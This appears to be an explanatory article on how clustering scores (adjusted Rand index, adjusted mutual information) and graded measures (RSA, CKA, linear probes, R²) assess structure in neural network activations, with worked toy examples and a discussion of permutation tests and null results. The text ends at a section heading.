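# Null results from clustering, the adjusted Rand index and probe accuracy in interpretability research

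## Measuring groups and measuring degrees in a network's activations

Neural networks, the programs behind current language models and image classifiers, learn from examples and store what they learn across millions or billions of numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers do. They often ask whether a network represents a distinction that people care about, such as the difference between nouns and verbs or between fear and grief, and they usually answer with a statistic.

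Different statistics can give quite different impressions of the same network. In *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026) used an algorithm to sort internal vectors from seven language models into 28 groups. Even at each model's best layer, the groups matched 28 human emotion labels only weakly, scoring 0.171 to 0.213 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is an identical grouping. A simple classifier trained on the labels recovered a fair part of them from the same layers. Its F1 scores, which penalise both missed cases and false alarms and equal 1 when classification is perfect, were 0.360 to 0.404.

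Both results can be right because the two procedures measure different properties of the vectors. The results also depend a good deal on whether a statistic preserves differences of degree. A partition statistic puts each item into exactly one group, then counts agreements. A graded statistic uses distances, similarities or continuous predictions without assigning items to groups.

### Activations, layers and labels

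A network processes an input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before and computes a new list from it. This new list is a vector called the layer's activations for that input, and researchers often call its entries neurons. A language model computes one vector at every layer for every token (a word or a fragment of one), so anyone who studies a sentence has to pick a layer and either pick a position in the text or average over positions.

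The activations of p neurons on n items form a table X with one row per item and one column per neuron. Each row can be treated as a point in p-dimensional space, so items with similar rows lie close together. The geometry of a representation means the arrangement of all these points.

Labels come from outside the network, for example from annotators who sorted Reddit comments by emotion or from a dictionary that gives each word's part of speech. A label can be a category or a quantity, and the same property can often be recorded as either. For example, a patient's temperature is a quantity, and "feverish" is a category that applies above a certain temperature.

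The rest of the arithmetic uses a toy example in which a layer has only one neuron. Its values for the words *freezing*, *cool*, *warm* and *boiling* are 0, 2, 3 and 5. An annotator has labelled the first two words "cold" and the last two "hot".

### Sorting items into groups

In the partition approach, researchers run the items through the network, save the activations, and then assign each item to a group. There are two common ways to form the groups.

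Clustering works without the labels. The most common algorithm, k-means, splits the points into k groups to minimize the sum of squared distances from points to their group centres. It begins with k provisional centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. The result can fall short of the best split, so researchers usually run the algorithm from several starting positions. For the four words with k = 2, the best split is *freezing* and *cool* against *warm* and *boiling*, with a sum of 4. Putting one of the extreme words in a group by itself gives 4.67.

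Classification uses the labels. A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained on activations to predict a label or a quantity, while the network itself stays fixed. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers that take the temperature at many places at once. Their classifier computes

$$f(h)=\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$$

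where h is the activation vector of one item. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b; the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the item goes to the label with the highest probability. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, they found that probe error on held-out images fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last layer they probed. A later layer cannot contain information about the image that the earlier ones lacked. What improved was the format: the categories became easier to separate with flat boundaries.

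The last step compares the groups with the labels. Clusters have no names, so the score can't depend on which one is called "cold". The adjusted Rand index (ARI) counts the pairs of items that both groupings put together or both keep apart. Adjusted mutual information (AMI), the score used in the emotion study, measures how much information one grouping gives about the other. Both subtract the agreement expected by chance, so identical groupings score 1 and the score expected by chance is 0. A probe outputs label names, so it can be scored by the share of answers it gets right or by the average of the F1 scores for each label.

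This procedure discards information at two points. First, assigning words to groups loses the distances between them. *Cool* and *warm* are 1 apart but in different groups, while *freezing* and *cool* are 2 apart but in the same group. Second, a probe gives the same answer for a probability of 0.51 as for 0.99.

The second loss comes from counting agreements. Mistaking *warm* for a cold word lowers a probe's accuracy as much as mistaking *boiling* for one. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) note in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* that classification accuracy stops at 100% however much further apart the patterns move. Similarly, the four words already have an ARI of 1, the maximum, and would keep it if their values were 0, 1, 99 and 100.

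### Keeping the distances

The graded approach starts from the same table X but does not assign items to groups. Its best-known method comes from neuroscience, where Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced it in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) to compare brain scans with computer models. The measuring points in a scan do not correspond one to one with the units of a model, so the two sets of activity cannot be compared directly. The method instead compares distances between items, which can be computed for any system that responds to the same items.

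Representational similarity analysis (RSA) takes three steps, which Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, set out for brain data and which carry over directly to networks. Record the activity pattern for each item. Compute the distance between every pair of patterns and enter it in a dissimilarity matrix. Correlate that matrix with another one, which may come from a second system or may encode a hypothesis. For the four words the dissimilarity matrix is:

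| | freezing | cool | warm | boiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| freezing | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| cool | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| warm | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| boiling | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The matrix mirrors itself across the diagonal, so six numbers carry everything. If D is this matrix and H is the hypothesis matrix, then

$$\mathrm{RSA}(D,H)=\mathrm{corr}\big(D_{ij},\,H_{ij}\big)\quad\text{over all pairs } i<j$$

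If H contains 0 for two words with the same label and 1 for two words with different labels, its correlation with D is 0.38. If H instead contains the differences between the words' positions on a temperature scale from 1 to 4, the correlation rises to 0.96. So k-means recovers the two labels perfectly, while RSA with a matrix built from those same labels gives only a modest correlation. In the label matrix, *cool* is as far from *warm* as *freezing* is from *boiling*, but these distances differ in the activations.

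The score also depends on the kind of correlation. Nili and colleagues prefer rank correlations, which only require the two matrices to order the pairs alike. For hypotheses with many tied entries, they recommend Kendall's tau-a. It compares every two entries within each matrix, then takes the number of comparisons that come out the same way in both matrices, subtracts the number that come out opposite ways, and divides by the total number of comparisons. By this measure, the label matrix scores 0.27 and the temperature scale 0.73. But 7 of the 15 comparisons are tied in the label matrix, so it could not have scored above 8/15, or 0.53, with any activations.

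Low values are thus normal when a hypothesis consists only of categories. In *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) used 0-and-1 matrices for parts of speech and verb classes. They warn against expecting high correlations from these matrices, since a high correlation would mean that the word vectors encoded a single simple relation and little else. They compare the correlations across hypotheses and stages of training, and include a control matrix with the same number and size of groups but randomly chosen words.

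Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a close relative that uses similarities in place of distances. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing networks. Let X and Y be two activation tables for the same n items, each with its column averages subtracted. Linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

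where the double bars with subscript F stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator looks like a comparison of neurons with neurons. It equals the overlap between two item-by-item tables, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, whose entries say how similar each pair of items is in each network. The denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. The two tables may have different numbers of columns, and Y may also hold labels or scores. For the four words, CKA is 0.98 with the temperature scale and 0.69 with the two labels.

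Regression keeps degrees in a different way, by predicting a quantity. If yᵢ is the true value for item i, ŷᵢ the prediction from its activations and ȳ the average, then

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

R² is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for guessing the average every time. On held-out items it can fall below 0, since a bad fit can do worse than guessing the average. In the toy case, R² for the temperature scale, fitted and scored on the same four words, is 0.98. This equals the CKA value because with one column on each side both formulas reduce to the squared correlation.

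With many neurons, linear CKA and the R² of a regression can differ widely. Kornblith and colleagues show that linear CKA weights each direction in the activation space by how much the activations vary along it, so a direction with little variance barely affects the score. A regression can still put a large weight on such a direction. A property encoded only in a low-variance direction can therefore have an R² near 1 and a CKA near 0.

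A linear probe can measure either groups or degrees, depending on what it predicts. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) reports both kinds of probe on the same text embeddings (vectors that a network computes for a whole passage). With the embedding model BGE-large, a regression on a continuous state-of-mind score reached an R² of 0.791, and a classifier for tiers of states of mind reached an F1 of 0.715. R² and F1 are different scales, so the higher R² is not evidence that the graded structure is stronger than the tiers.

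### What a study may be claiming

"The model represents emotion" can mean several things. Iyer and colleagues ask authors to specify whether they mean decodable information, unsupervised geometric organisation or causal use. For judging null results a somewhat finer list is useful:

- The information is decodable. A trained readout can recover it from activations, whether or not the model uses it. This is a weak claim. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that layers with random weights, before any training, already cut probe error from 8% to 2%.
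- It organises the geometry. Distances between items follow the property to a substantial degree. Kriegeskorte and Kievit draw a case in which all items form a single cluster and a straight line still separates the two classes, so decodability does not guarantee this.
- It forms discrete groups. Items with the same label lie together and apart from the rest. Temperature organises the four words above almost completely, yet the smallest distance in the whole matrix is the one between a cold word and a hot word.
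- It is graded within groups. Kriegeskorte and Kievit also draw two pairs of clusters: in one pair every item has its own distinct place, and in the other the items within a cluster are indistinguishable. A classifier for the two categories can score 100% on both.
- Two networks share it. This needs activations from both networks for the same items. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten networks of one design from different random starting weights, and for each layer looked for the most similar layer in another network. Linear CKA picked the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time and linear regression 45.4%. A high CKA by itself does not reveal which property the networks have in common.
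- The model uses it. Changing this part of the activations changes what the model does.

Unlike the others, the last claim cannot be established by a score computed from recorded activations and labels. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) explains why this holds for probes. Many different probes can reach the same accuracy while reading different directions in the activation space, and the accuracy does not show which of those directions, if any, the model relies on. To find out, researchers have to intervene, for instance by patching, which means replacing an activation with the one from another input and observing the output.

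Intervention experiments have found mismatches in both directions between what probes can decode and what affects a model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the vectors at the objects' positions, but patching those vectors no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching the vectors at those positions flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) decomposed a probe for true and false statements and found that the features most closely aligned with its direction need not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour. This result covers one probe in one setting, but it is enough to show that we can't assume in general that a model uses the features a probe weights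 heavily.

### Permutation tests and null results

How large a score is and whether it exceeds chance are separate questions. For the second, most studies use a permutation test, which compares the score with the scores obtained after shuffling the labels. The researcher computes the real score, shuffles the labels among the items, repeats the analysis (including the training of the probe, if there is one) and notes the new score. After m shuffles, of which b scored at least as high as the real data, the p-value is

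$$p=\frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, recommend this formula over the common shortcut b/m, which understates p by about 1/m and can return zero. The real ordering is one of the possible orderings, so a test that tried them all could never give a p-value of zero.

For CKA, where there may be no labels, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shuffle the rows of one table so that its items no longer line up with those in the other. The average CKA after shuffling is not zero, and it grows with the number of neurons relative to the number of items. Unlike ARI and AMI, raw CKA is not corrected for chance, so it has to be compared with the shuffled average rather than with zero.

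The number of shuffles limits how small a p-value can be. With 200 shuffles, the minimum is 1/201, or 0.00498. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* reports exactly this p-value for the R² of all five embedding models. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the R² values, but the identical p-values cannot be used to rank the models.

The number of items also limits how low the p-value can go. Four words have only 24 orderings. The temperature scale's RSA score of 0.96 is the highest that any of them can give, but the reversed order gives the same score, so p = 2/24, or 0.083. The test therefore misses the usual 0.05 threshold even though the correlation is almost perfect. Nili and colleagues put the minimum for this kind of test at seven items, and their software requires 20.

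"Null result" can therefore mean either a score near its chance value or a test that does not reject chance, and one can occur without the other. The four words give a high score, but the test does not reject chance. Nili and colleagues show the reverse in simulated brain data, where several hypothesis matrices had very small correlations with the target, yet all but one were significantly related to it.

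Neither kind of null result shows that structure is absent. A p-value is calculated on the assumption that there is no effect, so a high one cannot count as evidence for that assumption, as Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*. According to *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, a high p-value can also arise when there is a real effect but the sample was too small or too variable to detect it. Repeating the study does not necessarily help, because, as Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) point out in *Replication of null results*, one can virtually always "replicate" a non-significant finding by keeping the samples small enough.

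Showing that an effect is absent requires a different test, such as an equivalence test. The researcher decides beforehand how large an effect would have to be to matter, then checks whether the data rule out effects of that size. Halsey's invented example compares the heart rates of deer when walking and when rutting, with 10 beats per minute as the smallest difference of interest. An ordinary test gives p = 0.245, which many people would report as "no difference". Two one-sided tests then check whether the data exclude a difference of more than 10 beats in either direction. If they give p = 0.003 and p = 0.01, the researcher may conclude that any difference is too small to matter. If the second gives p = 0.437, the data are inconclusive and the researcher needs to measure more deer. An alternative is a Bayes factor, which compares how well "no effect" and a stated range of effects predict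 the data. Researchers often treat a ratio of 3 in favour of no effect as moderate evidence and a ratio of 10 as strong evidence.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, applied this standard to language models by altering the internal computation of eight models and asking them whether anything had changed. Their reports were scored by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered run gets a higher score than an unaltered one, with 0.5 as chance. The AUROC was about 0.5007, and an equivalence test bounded the advantage over chance below 0.15 percentage points. Ferrara also checked that the method could detect the ability if it were present. A model fine-tuned to report such changes correctly identified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs. In the two models for which Ferrara had calibrated the strength of the alteration, a linear probe on the activations detected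 it with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy, against 50% for guessing.

That is about as solid as a null result gets, but it covers only the statistic it was computed on. One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave the same yes-or-no answer in every trial that could be scored, for an AUROC of exactly 0.500, yet its confidence in that answer separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647. Similarly, an ARI confined to a narrow band around zero would rule out only a match between the labels and the groups that one algorithm found at one layer. The labels could still be decodable at that layer, or the distances between activations could still vary gradually with them.

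## How the adjusted Rand index turns partial agreement into a number near zero

The ARI can be near zero even when clusters and labels agree on clearly more items than expected by chance, because the index is computed from pairs of items rather than single items. If two equal classes and two equal clusters match on 60% of a large set of items, against 50% by chance, the ARI is about 0.04.

### Counting pairs

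Take ten temperature words, five with the label "cold" and five with the label "hot", and suppose that k-means puts one word of each kind in the wrong cluster:

| | cluster A | cluster B | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| hot | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| total | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Eight of the ten words are in the right place. To get the ARI, let nᵢⱼ be the number of items with label i in cluster j, aᵢ the size of label i, bⱼ the size of cluster j and n the number of items. Four pair counts are enough:

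$$T=\sum_{i,j}\binom{n_{ij}}{2},\quad L=\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2},\quad C=\sum_j\binom{b_j}{2},\quad N=\binom{n}{2}$$

N is the total number of pairs, here 45. L is the number of pairs that share a label, and C is the number that share a cluster. Both are 20. T is the number of pairs that share both a label and a cluster. Two cells hold four words each, and four words make six pairs, so T is 12.

The original Rand index, from 1971, is the share of pairs that are together in both groupings or apart in both. Here 12 pairs are together in both and 17 are apart in both, so the index is 29/45, or 0.64. But shuffled labels would score 0.51 on average. *On the Equivalence of Cohen's Kappa and the Hubert-Arabie Adjusted Rand Index* (Warrens, 2008) describes the correction that Lawrence Hubert and Phipps Arabie proposed in 1985, which subtracts this expected score from the index and divides the result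 by the difference between the maximum and expected scores.

Shuffling the labels leaves the group sizes alone, so L, C and N stay fixed and only T varies. Each same-label pair lands on a same-cluster pair with probability C/N, which makes the expected value of T equal to LC/N. Putting this into the correction gives

$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{T-LC/N}{\tfrac12(L+C)-LC/N}$$

For the ten words, LC/N is 8.89 and the ARI is (12 − 8.89)/(20 − 8.89), or 0.28.

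With so few words, the correction is easy to check. There are 252 ways to choose which five words to call cold. Two of them match the clusters exactly and have an ARI of 1. Another 50 match on eight words, as in the table, and have an ARI of 0.28. The other 200 match on only six and have an ARI of −0.08. The average over all 252 is exactly 0. A negative ARI therefore means only that the groupings share fewer pairs than an average shuffle, which happens here even when six of the ten words match.

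Warrens proves that the ARI equals Cohen's kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement between two raters, when the raters judge whether each pair of items belongs together. Kappa on the individual words would be (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6, but calculating it requires names for the clusters. Kappa on pairs of words, which can be calculated without names, is 0.28 for the same table.

The pair counts also connect the ARI to RSA. The labels and the clusters can each be turned into a dissimilarity matrix of 0s and 1s. If L equals C, the correlation between the two matrices is exactly the ARI. Otherwise the two values differ somewhat because the ARI is the harmonic mean of two components and the correlation is their geometric mean, as *Understanding the Adjusted Rand Index and Other Partition Comparison Indices* (Warrens and van der Hoef, 2022) shows. An ARI is therefore close to an RSA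 score that uses cluster membership instead of distances between activations.

### Adjusted mutual information

AMI starts from information instead of pairs. The mutual information of two groupings is

$$\mathrm{MI}=\sum_{i,j}\frac{n_{ij}}{n}\log\frac{n\,n_{ij}}{a_i b_j}$$

Mutual information (MI) measures how much knowing an item's cluster reduces uncertainty about its label. That uncertainty is the entropy of the labels, H = −Σ (aᵢ/n) log(aᵢ/n). MI cannot exceed the entropy of the labels or the entropy of the clusters.

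Raw mutual information favours groupings with many groups, whatever else they have in common, as Gates and Ahn (2017), in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*, note. Vinh, Epps and Bailey, in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, took up the question of whether such measures need a correction for chance, and their AMI has the same form as the ARI:

$$\mathrm{AMI}=\frac{\mathrm{MI}-E[\mathrm{MI}]}{\max-E[\mathrm{MI}]},\qquad E[\mathrm{MI}]=\sum_{i,j}\sum_m \frac{m}{n}\log\!\Big(\frac{n\,m}{a_i b_j}\Big)\frac{\binom{b_j}{m}\binom{n-b_j}{a_i-m}}{\binom{n}{a_i}}$$

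The last fraction is the probability that exactly m items with label i end up in cluster j after shuffling. Researchers choose the "max" in the denominator by convention, using the smaller of the two entropies, the larger, or their arithmetic or geometric mean. In the ten-word table, both entropies are 0.693 (with natural logarithms), so the choice makes no difference. MI is 0.193, its expected value is 0.060, and the AMI is 0.21.

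### Why the ARI squares the agreement

Now let there be two classes of equal size and two clusters of equal size, and let p be the share of items whose cluster matches their label. (This p has nothing to do with a p-value. It is at least one half, since the clusters can always swap names.)

Both groupings treat a pair alike if its two items are both in the right cluster or both in the wrong one. Two cold words that end up together in the hot cluster are still together. With many items, the probability of this is p² + (1 − p)², and its chance value is ½. So

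$$\mathrm{ARI}\approx\frac{p^2+(1-p)^2-\tfrac12}{1-\tfrac12}=(2p-1)^2$$

The quantity inside the square is the ordinary correlation. If +1 and −1 stand for the two labels and likewise for the two clusters, the product is +1 for a share p of the items and −1 for the rest, which gives a correlation r of 2p − 1. For a finite number of items the exact formula is

$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{(n-1)r^2-1}{n-2}$$

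This gives 0.28 for ten words with p = 0.8 and approaches 0.36 as n grows. For large n the values are:

| Share of items that match (p) | Correlation | ARI | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.53 |

Most of the ARI scale covers very good agreement. Going from 50% to 70% raises the ARI by 0.16, while going from 90% to 100% raises it by 0.36. AMI is lower than the ARI in every row.

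Squaring changes the scale but not the order. As long as the group sizes stay equal, a grouping with a higher p also has a higher ARI. Shuffling keeps the sizes fixed, so a permutation test on the ARI gives the same p-value as a two-sided test on the correlation. With 1,000 items, an ARI of 0.04 means that 600 match when 500 would match by chance. The number of matches varies between shuffles with a standard deviation of about 16, so 600 is more than six standard deviations above chance. A researcher who reports this as "no structure" has a clearly significant effect in hand. (With only a few dozen items the same score could easily be luck.)

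Comparisons between the ARI and a graded statistic also depend on whether that statistic is squared. R² and single-column CKA are squared, but a plain correlation is not. An ARI of 0.04 and a correlation of 0.2 (0.04 when squared) can describe the same table of counts, so a gap between them doesn't necessarily mean that one method detected something the other missed.

### When the labels are finer than the clusters

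The ARI can also be low when the clusters make no mistakes at all. Suppose that 28 labels of equal size, as many as in the emotion study, fall into seven families of four, and that k-means with seven clusters recovers the families perfectly. With many items, the probability that two random items share a label is 1/28, and every such pair also shares a cluster. The probability that they share a cluster is 1/7. Dividing each pair count by N,

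$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{\tfrac1{28}-\tfrac1{28}\cdot\tfrac17}{\tfrac12\big(\tfrac1{28}+\tfrac17\big)-\tfrac1{28}\cdot\tfrac17}=\frac{4}{11}\approx0.36$$

When k equal-sized labels nest perfectly in m equal-sized clusters, the ARI is 2(m − 1)/(k + m − 2). For example, if the network separates 28 emotion labels only into positive and negative, with 14 labels on each side and no errors, the ARI against the 28 labels is 0.07.

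The ARI is the harmonic mean of two components that Warrens and van der Hoef identify, each corrected for chance. The first is the proportion of same-label pairs that stay together in the clusters, and the second is the proportion of same-cluster pairs that share a label. For the seven families, the corrected values are 1 and 0.22. Reporting both would show that the clusters never split a label but do merge several. The ARI of 0.36 does not show this, and two equal classes with 20% of the items in the wrong cluster would get the same score.

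Asking k-means for 28 clusters does not solve the problem. If it divides each family into four equal clusters without regard to the labels, the ARI drops to 0.22, even though the clusters still separate the families. The low score partly reflects real mixing of the four labels within each family, but it would be wrong to conclude that the clusters have nothing to do with emotion.

Lippitt, Bedrick and Carlson (2026), in *Adjusted Similarity Measures and a Violation of Expectations*, describe a hierarchical ARI that replaces the average of L and C in the denominator with the smaller of the two. It equals 1 whenever one grouping fully determines the other, so the seven families score 1. The hierarchical ARI is useful for testing whether clusters fit a hierarchy, but it is a poor choice as the only score because hundreds of tiny clusters would also score 1 if each contained a single label.

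Adjusted mutual information (AMI) gives nested groupings higher scores than the adjusted Rand index does, but its value depends heavily on the convention for the maximum mutual information. For the seven families and 28 labels, AMI is about 0.58 if the maximum is the larger of the two entropies, 0.74 if it is their arithmetic mean, 0.76 if it is their geometric mean and 1 if it is the smaller entropy. An AMI for nested groupings is therefore hard to interpret if the paper doesn't name its convention.

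### Groups of unequal size

A group's influence on the ARI grows roughly with the square of its size, because the index counts pairs of items. A group of 20 items contains 190 pairs, while a group of 8 contains only 28. Warrens and van der Hoef show the effect with two invented tables, each with 56 items, labels of size 20, 20, 8 and 8, and clusters of the same sizes. The ARI is 0.90 when the clusters recover both large labels and completely mix the two small ones, but 0.36 when they recover both small labels and mix the large ones.

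In one real example, k-means sorted 336 proteins from the bacterium *E. coli*, which belong to eight classes, into four clusters. The ARI is 0.73. The two largest classes account for about 86% of the same-class pairs. Two other classes have just two proteins each, and k-means split both pairs across clusters, which hardly affected the score. This can matter a lot in interpretability, because the rare category (a deceptive answer, say) may be the one the researcher cares about.

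Imbalance can also limit the highest possible ARI. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 items have a common label and 100 have a rare one, and that k-means splits the items into two clusters of 500. With these group sizes, the ARI is highest when all 100 rare items land in the same cluster. The correlation between label and cluster is then 0.33, but the ARI is only 0.04. Squaring the correlation would give 0.11, so the square rule cannot be used to convert scores when the classes are unbalanced. A high share of matching items does not guarantee a high ARI either, since putting all 1,000 items in one cluster matches 90% of the labels but gives an ARI of 0.

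### What counts as chance

Correcting for chance requires assuming what a random grouping looks like, and this assumption can matter more than the choice of raw index. Warrens (2008), in *On Similarity Coefficients for 2 × 2 Tables and Correction for Chance*, shows that several coefficients become identical after correction, and that the expected value assumed under chance determines which corrected coefficient results.

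The standard ARI and AMI use the permutation model, which shuffles items among groups of fixed size. Gates and Ahn object that k-means fixes the number of clusters but not their sizes. They ran it 400 times on 1,797 images of handwritten digits, with ten clusters each time, and almost every run produced different cluster sizes. They propose drawing random groupings from all possible groupings with the same number of clusters, and keeping known labels fixed when a clustering is compared against them. On the digits, the standard ARI was consistently higher than this version, and many of the 400 runs ranked differently under the two.

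Changing the random model can also change the sign of the index. Gates and Ahn clustered the tissue samples from 35 studies of gene expression in cancer. In seven studies, agreement with the known classes was above chance under the permutation model but below chance under the fixed-number model, and in three it was below chance under the permutation model but above chance under the fixed-number model. Changes from above to below chance occurred even when the standard ARI was above 0.4.

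The corrected score depends on which random groupings set the baseline. Suppose ten labels cover equal numbers of items, and the items are grouped into five clusters, so that four labels each have their own cluster and the other six share the fifth. With many items, the Rand index is 0.70. Randomly reassigning items while keeping these cluster sizes gives an average of 0.58, so the ARI is 0.29. If the baseline is instead all groupings into five clusters, most have clusters of nearly equal size, which put fewer pairs of items in the same cluster. The average Rand index against these labels is then 0.74, and the corrected score is −0.15.

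The fixed-number model gives a below-chance score to clusters that isolate four labels perfectly. That may be the right way to score a clustering method, since a random grouping into five clusters would agree with the labels on more pairs. The permutation model seems more suitable for testing whether the clusters carry any information about the labels. Its zero is the average agreement over shuffled labels, and a permutation test also compares against shuffled labels.

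Other models let the group sizes vary at random. *Adjusting the adjusted Rand Index* (2020), for instance, uses a multinomial model and notes that fixed sizes are mainly a convenience for the calculation. The permutation model guarantees an average of zero under chance because it takes the group sizes from the data and holds them fixed. Lippitt and colleagues find that this guarantee no longer applies when a model takes the sizes from the data and then lets them vary. They construct one toy index that can never be positive after this kind of correction, and another that is zero for every possible dataset once they standardise it by its mean and standard deviation, so a null result from it would be worthless. No one uses either index on activations.

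### Choosing between ARI and AMI

The ARI is the better choice when the groups are similar in size and there are about as many label classes as clusters. It can be interpreted directly in terms of pairs of items, its maximum does not depend on a choice between entropies, and for two balanced classes the table above converts it into a share of matching items.

AMI is preferable when the group sizes differ and the small groups matter. Warrens and van der Hoef's two invented tables, with ARIs of 0.90 and 0.36, have AMIs of 0.83 and 0.59. Mixing up the large groups still lowers the score more than mixing up the small ones, but the gap between the AMIs is less than half the gap between the ARIs. Warrens and van der Hoef caution that information-based indices are also sensitive to imbalance, in a more complicated way. The two scales are not interchangeable, and converting the emotion study's AMIs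 into ARIs would require the underlying counts.

Neither index is enough by itself if the labels are nested or the rare classes are the interesting ones. Warrens and van der Hoef recommend reporting a chance-corrected score for every label and every cluster, or at least the distribution of these scores when there are many groups. A study with 28 labels would then report 28 label scores, which would show whether a low overall score comes from weak agreement across all labels or from a few large labels that are split between clusters.

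## Why k-means can miss labels that a linear probe reads

The adjusted Rand index can be low because the labels are nested, even when the clusters contain no errors. It can also be low because k-means formed clusters that have little to do with the labels. K-means tends to split the activations along the directions in which they vary most, whereas a linear probe can find a direction that separates the labels even if the activations vary far more in other directions.

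### What k-means optimizes

Let xᵢ be the activation vector of item i and x̄ the average over all items. If cluster j has nⱼ items and centre cⱼ, the total squared distance from the average splits into two parts:

$$\sum_i \lVert x_i-\bar x\rVert^2=\sum_j n_j\lVert c_j-\bar x\rVert^2+\sum_j\sum_{i\in j}\lVert x_i-c_j\rVert^2$$

The formula doesn't include the labels. Its left side depends only on the data, so when k-means minimizes the last term, it maximizes the one before it, which is large when the cluster centres lie far from the overall average.

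Ding and He proved in *K-means Clustering via Principal Component Analysis* that principal components, the directions along which data vary most, solve the k-means problem when items can belong to a cluster by degrees instead of all or nothing. With two clusters, the boundary therefore tends to cut across the direction of greatest variance, whether or not there is a gap in the data there. Density-peak clustering, as *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) explains, does need regions of low density between its clusters.

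### A weak label and a strong distraction

Suppose a layer has two neurons. A label with two equally common values shifts the first neuron to −1 or +1, and an unrelated factor, such as the topic of the text, shifts the second to −2 or +2. Each neuron also has random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the label separates items by 2 noise standard deviations and the topic by 4. Including the noise, the variance is 1 + 1 = 2 on the first neuron and 4 + 1 = 5 on the second, for a total of 7.

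With k = 2, the two obvious cuts are at zero on the first neuron and at zero on the second. Cutting on the second neuron puts the cluster centres at about −2.02 and +2.02 and lowers the average squared distance to the nearest centre from 7 to 2.93. Cutting on the first puts the centres at about −1.17 and +1.17 and lowers the average only to 5.64. k-means therefore splits the items by topic. Since topic and label are unrelated, the two labels are equally common in each cluster. The share of items whose cluster matches their label, p, is therefore one half, and the ARI, (2p − 1)², is 0.

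A linear probe can ignore the second neuron and classify each item by whether the first is above or below zero. It makes a mistake only when the noise pushes an item more than one standard deviation in the wrong direction, which happens 16% of the time, so its accuracy is 84%. If the label is coded as −1 and +1, its variance is 1, its covariance with the first neuron is 1, and that neuron's variance is 2, so a regression has an R² of 1²/(1 × 2), or 0.5.

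RSA falls somewhere in between. Take the squared distance between every two items, and correlate these distances with the label matrix of 0s and 1s. Noise adds 2 to the average squared distance on each neuron, a difference in label adds 4, and a difference in topic adds 16. Half of all pairs differ in topic, so the average squared distance is 2 + 2 + 8 = 12 for pairs with the same label and 16 for pairs with different labels. The squared distances have a variance of 164, of which the second neuron contributes 136. The 0s and 1s have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the correlation is

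$$r=\frac{(16-12)\times 0.5}{\sqrt{164}}\approx 0.16$$

If topic had no effect and the second neuron carried only noise, k-means would split the items by label. The four statistics respond quite differently to the presence of the topic:

| | with the topic | noise only on neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ARI, k = 2 | 0 | 0.47 |
| RSA, squared distances | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| R² | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probe accuracy | 84% | 84% |

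With 200 items, a permutation test would easily detect an RSA of 0.16. The same test on the ARI would correctly detect no effect, because the two clusters are unrelated to the label. That result would not show that the activations are unrelated to the label.

A larger k helps, up to a point. With k = 4, k-means finds the four combinations of label and topic, and about 84% of the items in each cluster share a label. The probability that two random items share both a cluster and a label is ¼ × (0.84² + 0.16²), or 0.183. They share a label with probability ½ and a cluster with probability ¼, so

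$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{0.183-\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14}{\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac14\right)-\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14}\approx0.23$$

Four equal clusters can't score above 0.5 on the adjusted Rand index (ARI) against two labels, even if each cluster contains only one label. If three unrelated binary factors were as strong as the topic, k-means would need 16 clusters to separate every combination, and the ARI would be only about 0.125.

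Rescaling the neurons so that each has a variance of 1, a common step before clustering, is also not enough. A cut by topic would still remove 81% of the second neuron's variance, while a cut by label would remove 68% of the first's. The topic cut removes more because its two groups are further apart relative to the noise. "k-means follows the largest variance" is thus a good rule of thumb but incomplete, since the two neurons here have equal variance.

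### Bananas and sheds

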